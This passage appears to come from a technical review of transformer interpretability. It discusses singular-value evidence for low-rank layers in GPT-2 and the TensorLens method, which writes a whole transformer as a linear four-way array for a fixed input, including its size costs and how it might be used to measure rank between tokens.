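Klein and colleagues also computed the singular values of the same arrays in a GPT-2 with standard attention, trained without a rank restriction. The values decay at similar rates along every mode, and the researchers take this as a sign that a rank far below the width is enough. If a whole layer really has low rank, it can hardly contain a high-rank mechanism, so this would support L3D's assumption more strongly than a low-rank circuit for one task does. However, singular values measure the size of the weights without accounting for the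 activations, and in the compression studies size was a poor guide to importance.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) uses a large array for a different purpose and doesn't limit its rank. For a given input, it holds fixed the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the factor by which each neuron scales its input. The whole transformer then becomes a linear map from all entries of the input tokens to all entries of the output tokens, which can be written as a four-way array. This array contains about 17 million numbers for a 16-token text in a model of width 256, and nearly 10 billion for 128 tokens at width 768, so Atad and colleagues used only models of up to a billion parameters.

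They used the array to find which input tokens matter most and to approximate simple relations, such as the one between an occupation and a place of work. They did not measure ranks with it, but it could be used that way. The part of the array that links one token to a later one is an ordinary matrix, and its singular values would show how many patterns pass between the two tokens on that input. The part that links a token to itself would not work for this, because the residual connections add an identity matrix at every layer, which gives that part nearly full rank whatever the circuits do.
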